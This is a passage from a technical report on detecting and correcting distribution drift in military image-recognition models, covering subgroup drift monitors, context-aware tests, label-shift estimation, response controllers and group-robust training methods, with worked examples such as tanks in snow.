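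The software can also measure, with little computation, how far a new image lies in the embedding space from its ten or so nearest neighbours in the reference sample. It flags the image if that distance exceeds, say, 99% of the same distances among the reference images. A drone unit that processes 10,000 ordinary images a day would then get about 100 false flags daily, which somebody has to review. The check also depends on the embedding, because if the network never learned to represent the difference between a launcher and a lorry, a launcher will lie close to the lorries and won't be flagged.

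Every detection method assumes something about what counts as normal, and SEI doubts that any will catch all unreliable predictions. SEI calls such detection a "last line of defense", behind thorough testing, monitors for known faults, and analysis of the conditions the model was designed for. An enemy may also craft inputs to fool both the model and its detector.

### Groups that the average hides

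Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and the model's accuracy on it falls from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, which is easy to miss even with full labels. If analysts label 1,000 images before the change and 1,000 after, a drop from 90% to 88.5% is only about one standard error, and chance often produces differences that large. A separate check on the group would detect the drop, because 30 points is more than three and a half standard errors even with only 50 images from the group on each side.

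The difficulty is knowing which groups to check. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) introduces DriftInspector, a tool that lists them automatically. It finds every combination of descriptive tags, such as an image's source, location and date, that covers at least a chosen share of the training data. For each combination, it compares accuracy in a reference window and a recent window, then divides the difference by its statistical uncertainty.

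The researchers tested the tool on two civilian datasets, with a minimum group share of 1%. This produced 192,099 overlapping groups in census records of people's incomes and 26,597 in photographs of celebrities. The usual cut-off of about two standard errors would flag nearly 10,000 of the census groups by chance, so the tool requires a score of 5. In each trial, the researchers picked a group at random and damaged its data by flipping labels in the census records or blurring the photographs.

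When the damaged group made up 10% of the data or more, ordinary monitors of overall accuracy detected the change almost perfectly. The methods differed more when the group was smaller. Averaged over all group sizes, DriftInspector missed 15% of the drifts in the census data, while DDM, a standard monitor of overall accuracy, missed 25%. In the photographs, DriftInspector missed 2% and DDM missed 12%. DriftInspector raised false alarms in fewer than 2% of the drift-free trials on either dataset. It performed worse when a whole population drifted. On one of four synthetic datasets it was right half the time, no better than chance, and the seven rival methods did about as badly.

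A military user would face two larger obstacles. DriftInspector measures accuracy, so it needs labels during use, as in online advertising, where people either click or don't. Giobergia and de Alfaro leave the unlabelled case to future work. The tool also tracks only groups that were reasonably common in training, which excludes the unfamiliar objects and wrecked tanks that Maven's models got wrong. Without labels, a unit can still run an input test separately for each sensor, area or time of day, since its own records include these. That would reveal a change in the images from one area, though not whether the model now gets them wrong.

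### Ignoring a permitted change of mix

Monitoring by group also reduces false alarms. An ordinary monitor with a day-and-night reference sample will raise an alarm every night, since a night-time batch contains no daytime pictures. Making the monitor less sensitive would cause it to miss more of the changes that matter. Cobb and Van Looveren let the operator name a context that may change freely, such as the time of day or the proportions of known subpopulations. Their test detects changes that the context doesn't explain. In their illustration, a night-time batch containing only wolves and owls should not raise an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch should.

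The method borrows from medical statistics. It treats "this image came from the field" like "this patient received the drug", and asks whether that makes a difference once the context is equal. For each context c it estimates the squared MMD between reference and field inputs, then averages over the contexts that occur in the field:

T = average over field contexts c of MMD²(P_ref(x|c), P_field(x|c))

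Contexts absent from the recent batch have no weight. The shuffling step must also change, because a plain shuffle would mix night images into the daytime sample. The software estimates how likely an image with a given context is to come from the field, and reassigns images with those probabilities. In Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments, some of them on image collections as large as ImageNet, the test detected changes within subpopulations without reacting to shifts in how common each one was.

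If tanks in snow rise from 2% of the data to 40%, an ordinary MMD test raises an alarm, but a test that compares snow images only with other snow images raises one only if the tanks in snow themselves look different. This comparison requires reference images from the same context, so a force moving from desert to jungle with no jungle images in its reference sample would need an out-of-distribution check.

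A change in group proportions can also be harmful. In the earlier camouflage net example, overall accuracy fell steeply although nothing changed within either group. A context-aware test that treats the share of nets as permitted context would raise no alarm. Users of such a test should therefore track the proportions separately and use them to weight the accuracy that testers measured for each group, which gives an estimate of overall accuracy.

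### RAND's shelf life for a model

Another approach is to estimate in advance how quickly a model will go out of date. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, examined two cybersecurity tasks, detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. It found distribution drift in the datasets for both tasks, and the drift was easier to detect in some datasets than in others.

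They recommend "dataset segmentation tests" for any AI-based cybersecurity system, with a KS test as an additional check. The segmentation tests give a decay rate for the data, which is used to estimate the model's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining. One way to run such a test is to sort a labelled dataset by date, train on the oldest part and measure accuracy on each later part. For example, a malware detector that starts at 96% accuracy and loses 1.5 points a month has a shelf life of six months if its users need at least 87%.

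Steier and colleagues conclude that a short shelf life also limits how well a model can perform, because if only recent data are useful, there are fewer examples to train on. Their advice is mainly for headquarters and other large organisations that have the computing power and staff to update systems regularly.

A shelf life suits malware detectors better than models that analyze aerial images, because attackers revise malware constantly, whereas snow can cover a front line overnight. An expiry date based on last year's decay rate would not help a unit the morning after that snowfall. But the date does prompt someone to label new data and retest the model even when no alarm has sounded, which is one of the few ways to discover concept drift. A shelf life makes sense as a maximum age, used together with a monitor.

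### Choosing a response after an alarm

Checking the equipment before changing the model can avoid needless retraining, because a drop of spray on a lens or a temperature recorded in the wrong unit can trigger the same alarm as a move to a new theatre. If only the class proportions have changed, correcting the model's outputs may be enough. For other alarms, the options are to adapt the model, ask for labels, restrict the model's use or hand the work to people.

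*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift2Act, a controller that makes this choice by calculation. It combines MMD, the change in entropy and, when labels are available, the change in calibration to estimate the probability of four situations: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift and drift in a subgroup. It has no separate category for a change in class proportions, which is a serious omission for military use.

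Each response has a cost in arbitrary units: 0.2 for recalibrating the confidence scores, 0.3 for handing selected inputs to a person, 1 for test-time adaptation, 1.5 for returning to an earlier approved version, and 12 for retraining. Each label costs 0.05. The controller weighs each response's expected benefit against its cost. It has a fixed budget for labels and must wait a minimum time between retrainings.

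A safety rule restricts the choice. The controller asks people to label a random sample of n recent inputs, measures the error rate R̂ on them, and adds a margin for uncertainty:

U = R̂ + margin(n, δ)

The margin is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate in the recent window stays below U at every time step. If U is within the limit, the controller may choose a response that uses few resources. If U exceeds the limit, people take over selected inputs from the model, and the controller schedules a time to restore an earlier version or retrain.

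The researchers compared policies on a stream of medical images from several hospitals, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrived after a delay of 50 time steps.

| Policy | Total cost | Breaches of the limit | Recovery time (steps) | Lowest worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 71% |
| Hand over uncertain inputs | 9.8 | 14 | 160 | 74% |
| Drift2Act without the safety rule | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 78% |
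| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 81% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 77% |
| Adapt continuously | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 79% |

The full controller recovered fastest and used less than half the resources of continuous adaptation. It also never breached the error limit, possibly in part because it handed over some inputs, and unanswered inputs can't count as errors. These results don't report what share it handed over. On a second stream, which moved between photographs, paintings and sketches, it breached the limit once, and its accuracy on the worst group fell as low as 61%. The safety rule limits average error, so the error for a small group can be much higher without triggering it. Lamaakal and colleagues allow for separate random samples from each group, but every group then needs its own labels.

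Checking the error rate takes a substantial number of labels. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single check, requires a margin of about 12 percentage points with 100 labels and a 5% chance that the bound fails. A model with 10 errors in 100 would then have an upper bound of 22% and fail a 20% limit. With 200 labels and the same error rate, the bound is just under 19%. A guarantee that holds at every time step generally needs a wider margin. At the paper's prices, 200 labels cost 10 units, nearly as much as retraining.

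The labels must also come from a random sample of everything the sensor recorded. Analysts in a headquarters mostly review what the model has detected, so their labels can be used to count false alarms but not missed vehicles. Someone has to look through images in which the model found nothing, which is tedious and easy to skip when analysts are busy.

Restricting use may be the most practical response when labels are scarce. A unit can stop automatically forwarding detections from snow-covered areas and continue elsewhere, provided its monitor tracks drift separately by area or condition. The usual last resort is to hand work to people. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* describes a monitor for network-defence software that is meant to pass situations the software can't handle to human experts. With imagery, staff time limits how much people can review.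 Checking 10,000 images at one minute each takes 167 hours, which would require about 21 analysts to each work an eight-hour shift. Three analysts could check only 1,440 images in a shift, so a unit of that size needs to decide before the alarm which roads and kinds of target they will check first.

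## How can a model be corrected when the proportions of classes change?

Correcting a model's scores for new class proportions takes only one multiplication per class, which even a small computer on a drone can manage. In *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, Xiao and Snoek (2024) surveyed more than 400 papers on test-time adaptation and found that the large majority of methods address covariate shift (changes in the inputs), while work on label shift (changes in class proportions) is recent.

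The detector from the first section finds 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of each, and it flags any object it scores above 0.5. In a new sector, it flags 14% of objects. The unit using it wants to know how many of the objects there are military vehicles, and how far to trust a score of 0.80.

### Reweighting the scores

Bayes' rule connects what a class looks like with the probability of the class once the input is known:

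P(x|y) = P(y|x) · P(x) / P(y)

The rule holds in training and in the field. Under label shift each class looks the same in both, so P_train(x|y) equals P_field(x|y). Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives

P_field(y|x) = P_train(y|x) · [P_field(y) / P_train(y)] · [P_train(x) / P_field(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so nobody needs to know it. The software multiplies each class score by the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, then divides by the total so that the scores add up to one:

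corrected score of class y = r(y) · s(y) / Σ r(k) · s(k), where r(y) = new share of y / old share of y

Here s(y) is the model's original score for class y, and the sum runs over all classes k. If 10.6% of the objects in the new sector are military, the ratio is 0.106/0.5 = 0.212 for military vehicles and 0.894/0.5 = 1.788 for everything else. If the model gives an object a score of 0.80 for "military" and 0.20 for "other", multiplying each score by its ratio gives 0.170 and 0.358. Dividing 0.170 by the sum of these two products gives a corrected probability of about 0.32 that the object is military.

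With only two classes, the correction always keeps the objects in the same order, so an analyst who works down a ranked list will see the same list. It changes the probability assigned to each object, and therefore which objects pass a given threshold, but it doesn't make the model any better at telling a tank from a lorry.

### Estimating the new proportions from the alarm rate

The figure of 10.6% comes from the alarms. If π is the military share, the detector should flag 90% of that share and 5% of the rest:

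0.14 = 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)

Solving for π gives (0.14 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 10.6%. The raw alarm rate of 14% overestimates π because it includes false alarms from the much larger number of civilian objects.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this to any number of classes with a method called black-box shift estimation. The method uses labelled images held back from training to measure a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. Multiplying this matrix by the unknown class proportions gives the answer rates the model should produce in the field, so multiplying the observed answer rates by the inverse of the matrix recovers the proportions. Epidemiologists used an early form of the idea in the 1960s to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test.

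The method works only if each class looks the same as before and every class in the field appeared in training. If rocket launchers were absent from the training set, their old share is zero, so their ratio is undefined. The confusion matrix must also be invertible, which means the model has to respond differently to each class. A detector that flagged 30% of military vehicles and 30% of everything else would flag 30% of any mixture, so its alarm rate would contain no information about the mix. The model's scores don't need to be accurate probabilities, because the calculation uses only its answers.

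A weak detector passes the invertibility condition but gives a poor estimate. With 1,000 objects, chance alone moves the 14% alarm rate by about 1.1 points (one standard error). Dividing by 0.85 gives a standard error of about 1.3 points in the estimated military share. For a detector with a 30% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, the divisor is 0.10, and the standard error rises to about 13 points, more than the share itself. Similarly, the error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove shrinks with more labelled and unlabelled data and grows quickly as the matrix gets close to non-invertible.

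Estimates can also fall outside the possible range. If the detector flags only 4% of objects, the formula gives a military share of −1.2%. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero. When a model never predicts some rare class, they suggest merging that class with others. A unit might then estimate the share of all armoured vehicles even if it can't estimate the share of each type.

### Estimating them from the scores

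Flagging an object discards information, because a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 both count as one alarm. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the scores themselves. Their procedure is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a statistical model when part of the data, here the labels, is missing. It has two steps:

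1. Correct every object's scores with the current estimate of the class proportions, starting from the training proportions.
2. Average the corrected scores over all objects, and use the averages as the new estimate.

The software repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. Each round makes the observed data at least as probable as before.

The example shows how this works using only whether each object was flagged. With equal classes, a flagged object is military with probability 0.90/0.95, or 95%, and an unflagged one with probability 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%. In the new sector 14% of objects are flagged, so the first average of these probabilities is 0.14 × 95% + 0.86 × 9.5%, or about 21%. Correcting the scores for a share of 21% and averaging again gives 14%. The next two rounds give 12% and 11%, and the estimate settles at 10.6%, the same answer as before. The two methods can give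 different answers when EM uses the full range of scores.

EM also requires each class to look the same as in training, and enough field data for stable averages. Its extra requirement is that the scores be accurate probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often over-confident and need calibrating first. It distinguishes between calibrating only the top score and calibrating the scores for every class, and EM uses them all. The Air Force program that was 90% confident and 25% accurate would have been a bad candidate for EM. In the extreme case of a model that gives only scores of 0 and 1, EM can't correct the estimate, because multiplying and renormalising doesn't change those scores. The estimate would stay at the raw alarm rate of 14%.

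Saerens and colleagues compared the two estimates on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and tested it on mixes in which one class made up 10% to 90% of the cases. When that class's true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true share would have given. On records of diabetes patients, where the true share was 20%, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% with EM and to 74.4% with the confusion matrix.

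The comparison puts the confusion-matrix method at a slight disadvantage, because Saerens and colleagues measured the matrix on the same data they used to train the network. A model usually makes fewer errors on its training data than on new data, so the matrix probably understated the false-alarm rate and the formula subtracted too little. Measuring the matrix on held-back images avoids this bias. Even so, the gap in final accuracy was usually small.

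The gap between the two methods is larger when the training classes are very unequal. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) tested both on photographs of 100 kinds of object. When the most common class had about 50 times as many training images as the rarest, accuracy after correction on one strongly unbalanced test mix was 53% with EM and 45% with the confusion matrix. When the ratio was five to one, both reached about 68%. Military collections often contain few examples of the most important targets, which favours EM, provided the model's scores are calibrated.

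It helps to check first whether the proportions have changed. Saerens and colleagues compare how probable the new data are under the old and the new proportions, and correct the model only if the difference is statistically significant. On their artificial data, the test detected every real change and raised no false alarms in ten runs where the proportions stayed the same. Unnecessary correction lowered accuracy on these data by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

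### What snow does to the estimate

Both estimates assume that each class still looks the way it did before. Suppose snow makes lorries and sheds look like armour, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12%. Most of the military vehicles have also left, and only 2% of objects are now military. The detector flags 0.90 × 2% + 0.12 × 98%, or 13.6% of objects. The unit doesn't know that the false-alarm rate has changed, so it still subtracts 5% and divides by 0.85, and estimates that about 10% of objects are military.

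| | Before the snow | After the snow |
|---|---|---|
| True military share | 10.6% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 12% |
| Objects flagged | 14% | 13.6% |
| Estimated military share | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Alarms that are right | 68% | 13% |

The estimate is five times too high. In a sector with 10,000 objects, headquarters would believe it faced about 1,000 military vehicles when there were 200. It would also expect about two in three alarms to be correct, when only about one in eight would be. The alarm rate hardly moved, so monitoring it would not reveal the error. EM has the same weakness, because a shed that looks like a tank gets the same score as a tank.

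The images do contain evidence of this problem, and Lipton and colleagues propose a test for it. The software weights the labelled training images by the estimated ratios, then compares them with the field images using the same kind of similarity measure as MMD. If the label-shift assumption holds, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. Reweighting desert images can't make them match snowy ones, so the test should fail here and the unit should stop trusting the 10.1%.

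Checking some alarms by hand is even simpler. If the estimate were right, a random sample of 20 alarms would contain about 13 military vehicles, but after the snow it would contain about three. An analyst can look at 20 images in a few minutes, which is enough to show that the estimate is badly wrong, though not to give a precise new one.

A unit that has labelled snow images can correct the estimate by using them to measure the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate in snow. If these are 90% and 12%, the formula becomes (0.1356 − 0.12)/0.78, which gives the true 2%. The correction therefore works in each condition for which someone has measured these rates.

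### Proportions that keep changing

The example so far assumes that the mix changes once, but on a real road it may change every hour, as convoys pass and civilians go home before curfew. The obvious approach is to repeat the estimate on the most recent objects, but choosing how many to include involves a compromise. In the example, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with a window of 1,000 objects and about 4 points with a window of 100. The longer window gives a steadier estimate but reacts more slowly, because it still includes yesterday's traffic when a convoy arrives.

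This problem is called *online label shift*. Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, solve it by making a crude estimate of the mix from each object. In the example, a flagged object gives a military share of (1 − 0.05)/0.85, or 112%, and an unflagged one gives (0 − 0.05)/0.85, or −6%. Neither is a possible share, but if 14% of objects are flagged, the estimates average 10.6%. An algorithm then combines running averages over different periods, relying on long periods while the mix is stable and short ones when it changes. It does not require advance information about how much the mix will change.

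The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about its regret, meaning the extra loss compared with a better-informed rival. The rival here is the same model, corrected at every step with the true proportions:

R(T) = Σ [loss at step t with estimated shares − loss at step t with true shares]

T is the number of steps. Let V be the total movement of the class proportions, added up over all steps. A swing from 10% to 50% military adds 0.8 to V, 0.4 for each of the two classes. Baby and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows no faster than

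T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) + √T

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Users care about the regret per step. If the mix moves a fixed total amount and then settles, running eight times as long roughly halves the main term of that regret. If the mix swings widely at every step, V grows as fast as T and the guarantee is useless, because each estimate is out of date as soon as it is made.

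This guarantee compares the model with itself, so a poor model can have low regret and still be wrong most of the time. It covers the average over the whole period, so the model can still perform badly for an hour just after a column arrives. It also assumes that the classes keep looking the same. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents an earlier method that reaches the same rate by updating the model's parameters. That method's guarantee also holds only in expectation, so an individual deployment could do worse.

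Baby and colleagues used satellite images of land cover to simulate 1,000 steps with ten new images at each, making the class proportions either jump at random or rise and fall in a wave. Without correction, the model was wrong 13% of the time. With jumps, their method cut the error to 9.2%, against 10% for a plain average of everything seen so far. With waves, both methods had an error of 9.6%. A model corrected with the true proportions would have been wrong only about 4% of the time, so both methods missed most of the possible gain. The shifts were simulated by resampling, which keeps the look of each class fixed, but on a real front line that would change too.

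The order in which inputs arrive can also help. A vehicle that follows three tanks down a road is more likely to be a tank than one that follows three buses. The method in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) learns from the stream how often each class follows each other class, and uses this as a prior that changes with every input. If the order carries no information, the method returns to the model's own scores. On data from wildlife cameras, body sensors and social-media posts, it raised the accuracy of unadapted models by about 1.5 points on average, and by up to 6.35%. Convoys probably have at least as much order as wildlife, but the paper includes no military data.

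### Correcting for class and background together

A change of season usually alters backgrounds as well as class proportions, and correcting only for the proportions can then make the model perform worse. For example, half the vehicles in a training set might be military, with most of the military ones on sand and most of the civilian ones in snow.

| | Training share | Field share |
|---|---|---|
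| Military, sand | 45% | 1% |
| Military, snow | 5% | 9% |
| Civilian, sand | 5% | 9% |
| Civilian, snow | 45% | 81% |

The model gives a vehicle that is plainly standing in snow a 30% chance of being military. The military share of all vehicles has fallen from 50% in training to 10% now, so the ordinary correction cuts this estimate to about 4.5%. But among vehicles in snow, the military share was 10% in training and still is, so the original 30% was right. That estimate already reflected how rare military vehicles are in snow, and the ordinary correction counted that rarity a second time.

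*Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating each combination of class and background as a separate class. The model learns to score all four combinations, and EM estimates their proportions in the field. The usual formula then corrects the scores, and the software adds each class's scores across backgrounds to get the probability of that class. For the vehicle in snow, both remaining combinations have a ratio of 1.8, so the score stays at 30%.

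The method assumes that each combination of object and background looks the same in training and in the field, which is a weaker assumption than requiring this of each class as a whole. But it needs training images of every combination, labelled for both object and background. Sun and colleagues also calibrate the scores on held-out data, and they train the model as if all combinations were equally common so that it doesn't learn to recognise the background instead of the object. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes an older method in which an algorithm finds the subgroups within each class, which would help where nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

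Sun and colleagues trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, on data in which the condition was strongly correlated with the patient's sex. They tested it on 21 mixes of sex and condition, ranging from the training correlation to its opposite. The uncorrected model got steadily worse as the mix moved further from the training data. Models designed to ignore sex performed about equally on all mixes, and the corrected model did better overall than either. A background can likewise be useful evidence, as long as the model has an up-to-date estimate of how often it occurs with each class.

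On the bird photographs mentioned in the first section, where waterbirds on land are rare in training and common in testing, the method raised average accuracy from 93.2% with ordinary training to 95.2%. On a set of online comments, it reached only 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ordinary training. The largest group of comments grew from 55% of the data in training to 65% in testing, which favored a model that had learned that group especially well. The method will therefore probably help an armed force most when rare combinations become common, and may not help at all when groups that were already common in training become more common in the field.

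Every extra attribute multiplies the number of groups. Two classes with three backgrounds, two lighting conditions and two states of damage make 24 groups, and some of them will have hardly any training images. Preparing a model for such rare groups is mainly a task for the period before deployment.

### Why the hit rate on a rare class can fall

A correct estimate of the proportions improves overall accuracy, but it can make a model miss more of the rare objects that matter most. In a companion to their paper on EM, whose title also begins *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier*, Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker found an example in a satellite image. They trained a simple model on 200 pixels from each of 11 kinds of land cover, then had it label the remaining 1.44 million pixels. The table gives the error rates for four kinds and for the whole image.

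| Land cover | Share of pixels | Uncorrected | Corrected with EM | Corrected with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivated soil | 29.7% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| Discontinuous urban areas | 23.1% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Roads | 0.7% | 32.2% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Railways | 0.2% | 25.2% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
| Whole image | 100% | 33.6% | 27.8% | 27.5% |

The correction reduced the total error by almost six percentage points, as intended, but the share of road pixels the model found fell from 68% to 24%. With the true proportions instead of EM's estimates, it found only 15%, because EM had overestimated the share of roads at 1.4% and so penalised them less. Urban pixels were 33 times as common as road pixels, so the model made the fewest errors by classifying every doubtful pixel as urban. A more complex model had lower error rates on nine of the 11 kinds of land cover, but its total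 error was higher, at 32.3%.

The same thing happens to the detector in the example. After the correction, an object needs an original score of about 0.89 to reach a corrected score of 0.5. If the unit keeps its threshold at 0.5, it no longer flags military vehicles with original scores between 0.5 and 0.89, and the hit rate drops below 90%. Most objects in that range are civilian, so the correction reduces the number of errors, but keeping the threshold at 0.5 is a good decision only if missing a military vehicle and raising a false alarm are equally bad.

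They rarely are, so someone has to set the costs separately. An object is worth flagging when its corrected probability p satisfies

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If an alarm only places an image in an analyst's queue, a miss might be nine times as bad as a wasted look. The threshold is then 0.10, and the object with a corrected score of 0.32 goes to the analyst. This threshold corresponds to an original score of about 0.48, so the hit rate returns to roughly 90%. If the alarm feeds into a decision to fire, a commander may regard a false alarm as 99 times as bad as a miss. The threshold is then 0.99, far above the object's score of 0.32. Reaching it would take an original score of about 0.999, and few models' scores have been tested so close to certainty.

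Entering a military share that is too high saves a step and keeps the hit rate up, but the resulting probabilities are false for any purpose other than raising those alarms. For example, staff who add up the scores to estimate enemy strength would get too high a total. The class proportions are facts about the sector that the unit can estimate. The seriousness of each kind of error is a judgement about consequences, and it can differ between two users of the same detection.

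A force can also choose a setting that doesn't depend on the class proportions. Saerens and colleagues mention the minimax rule, which prepares for the least favourable proportions and so limits the damage if the estimate is wrong. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, they left out the field proportions and used the model as trained for equally common groups. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 68% to 79% on the online comments. If a unit can't trust its estimate of the proportions, for instance after the first snow, this approach makes its results depend less on that estimate but lowers average accuracy somewhat.

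## What can be done before deployment for rare or unseen groups?

A model has to learn to recognise a tank in snow through training, because correcting its scores for new proportions doesn't improve that ability. This training is easiest before deployment, while developers still have labelled images, computing power and time to test the result.

### Why ordinary training neglects small groups

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it doesn't. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. If group g makes up a share p_g of the training set and has an average loss of L_g, then

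average loss = Σ p_g · L_g

Suppose 2% of the images show tanks in snow. Cutting the loss on those images from 2 to 1 lowers the average loss by 0.02. Cutting the loss on all the other images by 0.021 lowers the average slightly more, so a small gain on the common groups outweighs a large gain on the rare one.

Average loss also rewards shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but not in other conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning. In the first section's example, the model takes a shortcut by classifying the sand instead of the tank, because sand is much easier to recognise.

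Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the bird dataset mentioned earlier to study such shortcuts. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary neural network learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images it was 97.3% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate in its worst group. It had apparently memorised exceptions such as the waterbirds on land and relied on the background for the rest.

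The network may still have learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a similar network on data in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with backgrounds and 93.7% when the birds were shown against plain grey. For a network trained only on birds with the expected background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

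That is encouraging for anyone whose model has learned to rely on sand, although earlier training on ImageNet helped these networks. The researchers recovered the object less well on an artificial dataset where a very simple shortcut always worked and the object was much harder to recognise. A small, blurred tank on bright sand might be closer to that case than to the birds.

### Changing how much each group counts

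The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss of each example by 1/p_g, where p_g is its group's share of the training data. An image of a tank in snow then counts 50 times and any other image about once, so both groups contribute equally to the total loss. Resampling has a similar effect: developers either draw images from the small groups more often or discard images from the large ones until all groups are the same size. Discarding works surprisingly well, even though balancing the four groups of birds this way leaves only 224 of 4,795 images.

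Fixed weights are a guess about how much help each group needs, and a small group may be easy while a larger one is hard. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. Like a high worst-group accuracy, a low worst-group loss limits the damage from any change in the groups' proportions. Developers only have to know which groups exist, without predicting how much armour the enemy will send or how often it will snow.

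The software gives each group a weight q_g, and the weights add up to one. It repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high losses:

new q_g = q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ q_k · exp(η · L_k)

The sum runs over all groups k, and η sets how fast the weights change. The software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss, Σ q_g · L_g. Suppose the loss is 0.2 for tanks on sand and 1.2 for tanks in snow, and both groups start with a weight of 0.5. With η set to 1, the weight for snow rises to 0.73 and the weight for sand falls to 0.27. Snow now counts almost three times as much as sand, however few snow images there are. If the loss for snow later drops below the loss for sand, the weights start to move back.

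Group DRO has little effect on a network that fits its training images perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero. Reweighting has the same problem, because a loss near zero stays near zero even when multiplied by 50. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with blond men making up less than 1% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. They then added a penalty on large parameters, which stops a network from memorising every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training, because the network lost accuracy on the blond men first. Stopping training early had a similar effect.

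After each method was tuned, worst-group accuracy on these photographs was 48% with ordinary training, 83% with reweighting and 89% with group DRO. On a text task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, the figures were 66%, 65% and 78%. Reweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training there, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Group DRO lowered average accuracy on the birds from 97.0% to 93.5%, a drop that an armed force would notice in any month when the common groups stay common.

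It also protects only against changes between groups, not within them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested changes within the smallest group. On the celebrity photographs, a competing method called PDE had done very well on the original test, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% when the make-up of that group shifted. Developers who train on tanks in light snow and label the group "tanks in snow" could see a similar drop in a blizzard.

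### Retraining only the last layer

If the earlier layers already represent the tank and the last layer only gives too much weight to the sand, replacing the last layer should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues first train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data. Then they replace the last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers from every group, keeping the other layers unchanged. They repeat this second step ten times with different balanced samples and average the results. Once the earlier layers have processed the images, retraining the last layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with 1.2 million images.

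The methods differ in how much information about group membership someone must record. Group labels must cover the setting as well as the object, such as whether a tank stands in snow. The table gives results from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. One of the methods compared, Just Train Twice, uses a first model to find the difficult examples, then gives them more weight when training a second model.

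| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on held-out images | Worst group, birds | Worst group, hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Discarding images until groups are equal | All | For tuning | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | For tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | All | For tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Retraining the last layer | None | For tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% |

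Retraining the last layer does about as well as group DRO and needs far fewer group labels. A force with 100,000 old images would only need to collect a few hundred new ones and sort those by terrain and weather, instead of sorting all the old ones.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the group balance of the training set and the held-out set separately. It found that retraining the last layer on the held-out set improved worst-group accuracy when that set was better balanced than the training set, but not when the balance was the same. Some researchers had earlier reported improvements using held-out data as unbalanced as the training set, but these came mostly from steps that balanced the groups indirectly, such as equalising the classes or giving more weight to images the first model got wrong. A developer who retrains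 the last layer on another thousand desert images should therefore expect no improvement in snow.

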